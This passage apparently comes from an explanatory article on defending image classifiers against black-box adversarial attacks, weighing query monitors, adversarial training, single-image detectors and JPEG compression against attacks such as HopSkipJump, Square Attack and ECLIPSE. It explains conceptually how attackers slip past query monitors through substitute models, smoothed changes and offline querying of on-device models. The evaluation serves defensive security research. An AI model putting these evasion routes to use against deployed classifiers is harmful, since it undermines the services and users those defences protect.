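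*Dashed Line Defense* calls this worst case a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy. This claim holds at most for the attacks tested, because a new attack could do better.

Neither defence hinders hard-label attacks, because both preserve the label. A HopSkipJump attacker would receive exactly the same labels as before.

### Attacks that leave no sequence

A query monitor cannot detect an attack if the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and sends only the finished picture, because the monitor has no earlier attempts to compare it with. The attacker may query the service to train the substitute, but those queries can be ordinary, unrelated pictures.

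Li and colleagues leave substitute-model attacks outside Blacklight's scope and recommend combining it with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples.

Adversarial training makes attacks harder but does not stop them. In experiments by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, it lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 91.69% to 87.76%. HopSkipJump still succeeded every time, although the average distance between its adversarial images and the originals after 5,000 queries rose from 0.41 to 0.75.

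Wang and colleagues suggest adding a detector for finished adversarial examples. Panebianco and colleagues tested one that examines the frequencies in a single picture. It separated Square Attack's pictures from unaltered ones with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.50 against ECLIPSE, their own attack. ECLIPSE uses a substitute model to choose which parts of the picture to change and smooths its changes, which makes them harder to spot.

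Compressing uploaded images as JPEGs can also help. Only 2% of SimBA's finished examples remained almost fully effective after compression, compared with 15% for Square Attack and 19% for ECLIPSE. But if the service compresses every query before classifying it, an attacker who builds the example by querying will select changes that survive compression.

Query monitoring is also useless when customers can run the classifier themselves. Anyone with a phone or car that contains the model can query it offline as often as they like, then use the resulting adversarial image against other copies of the model.
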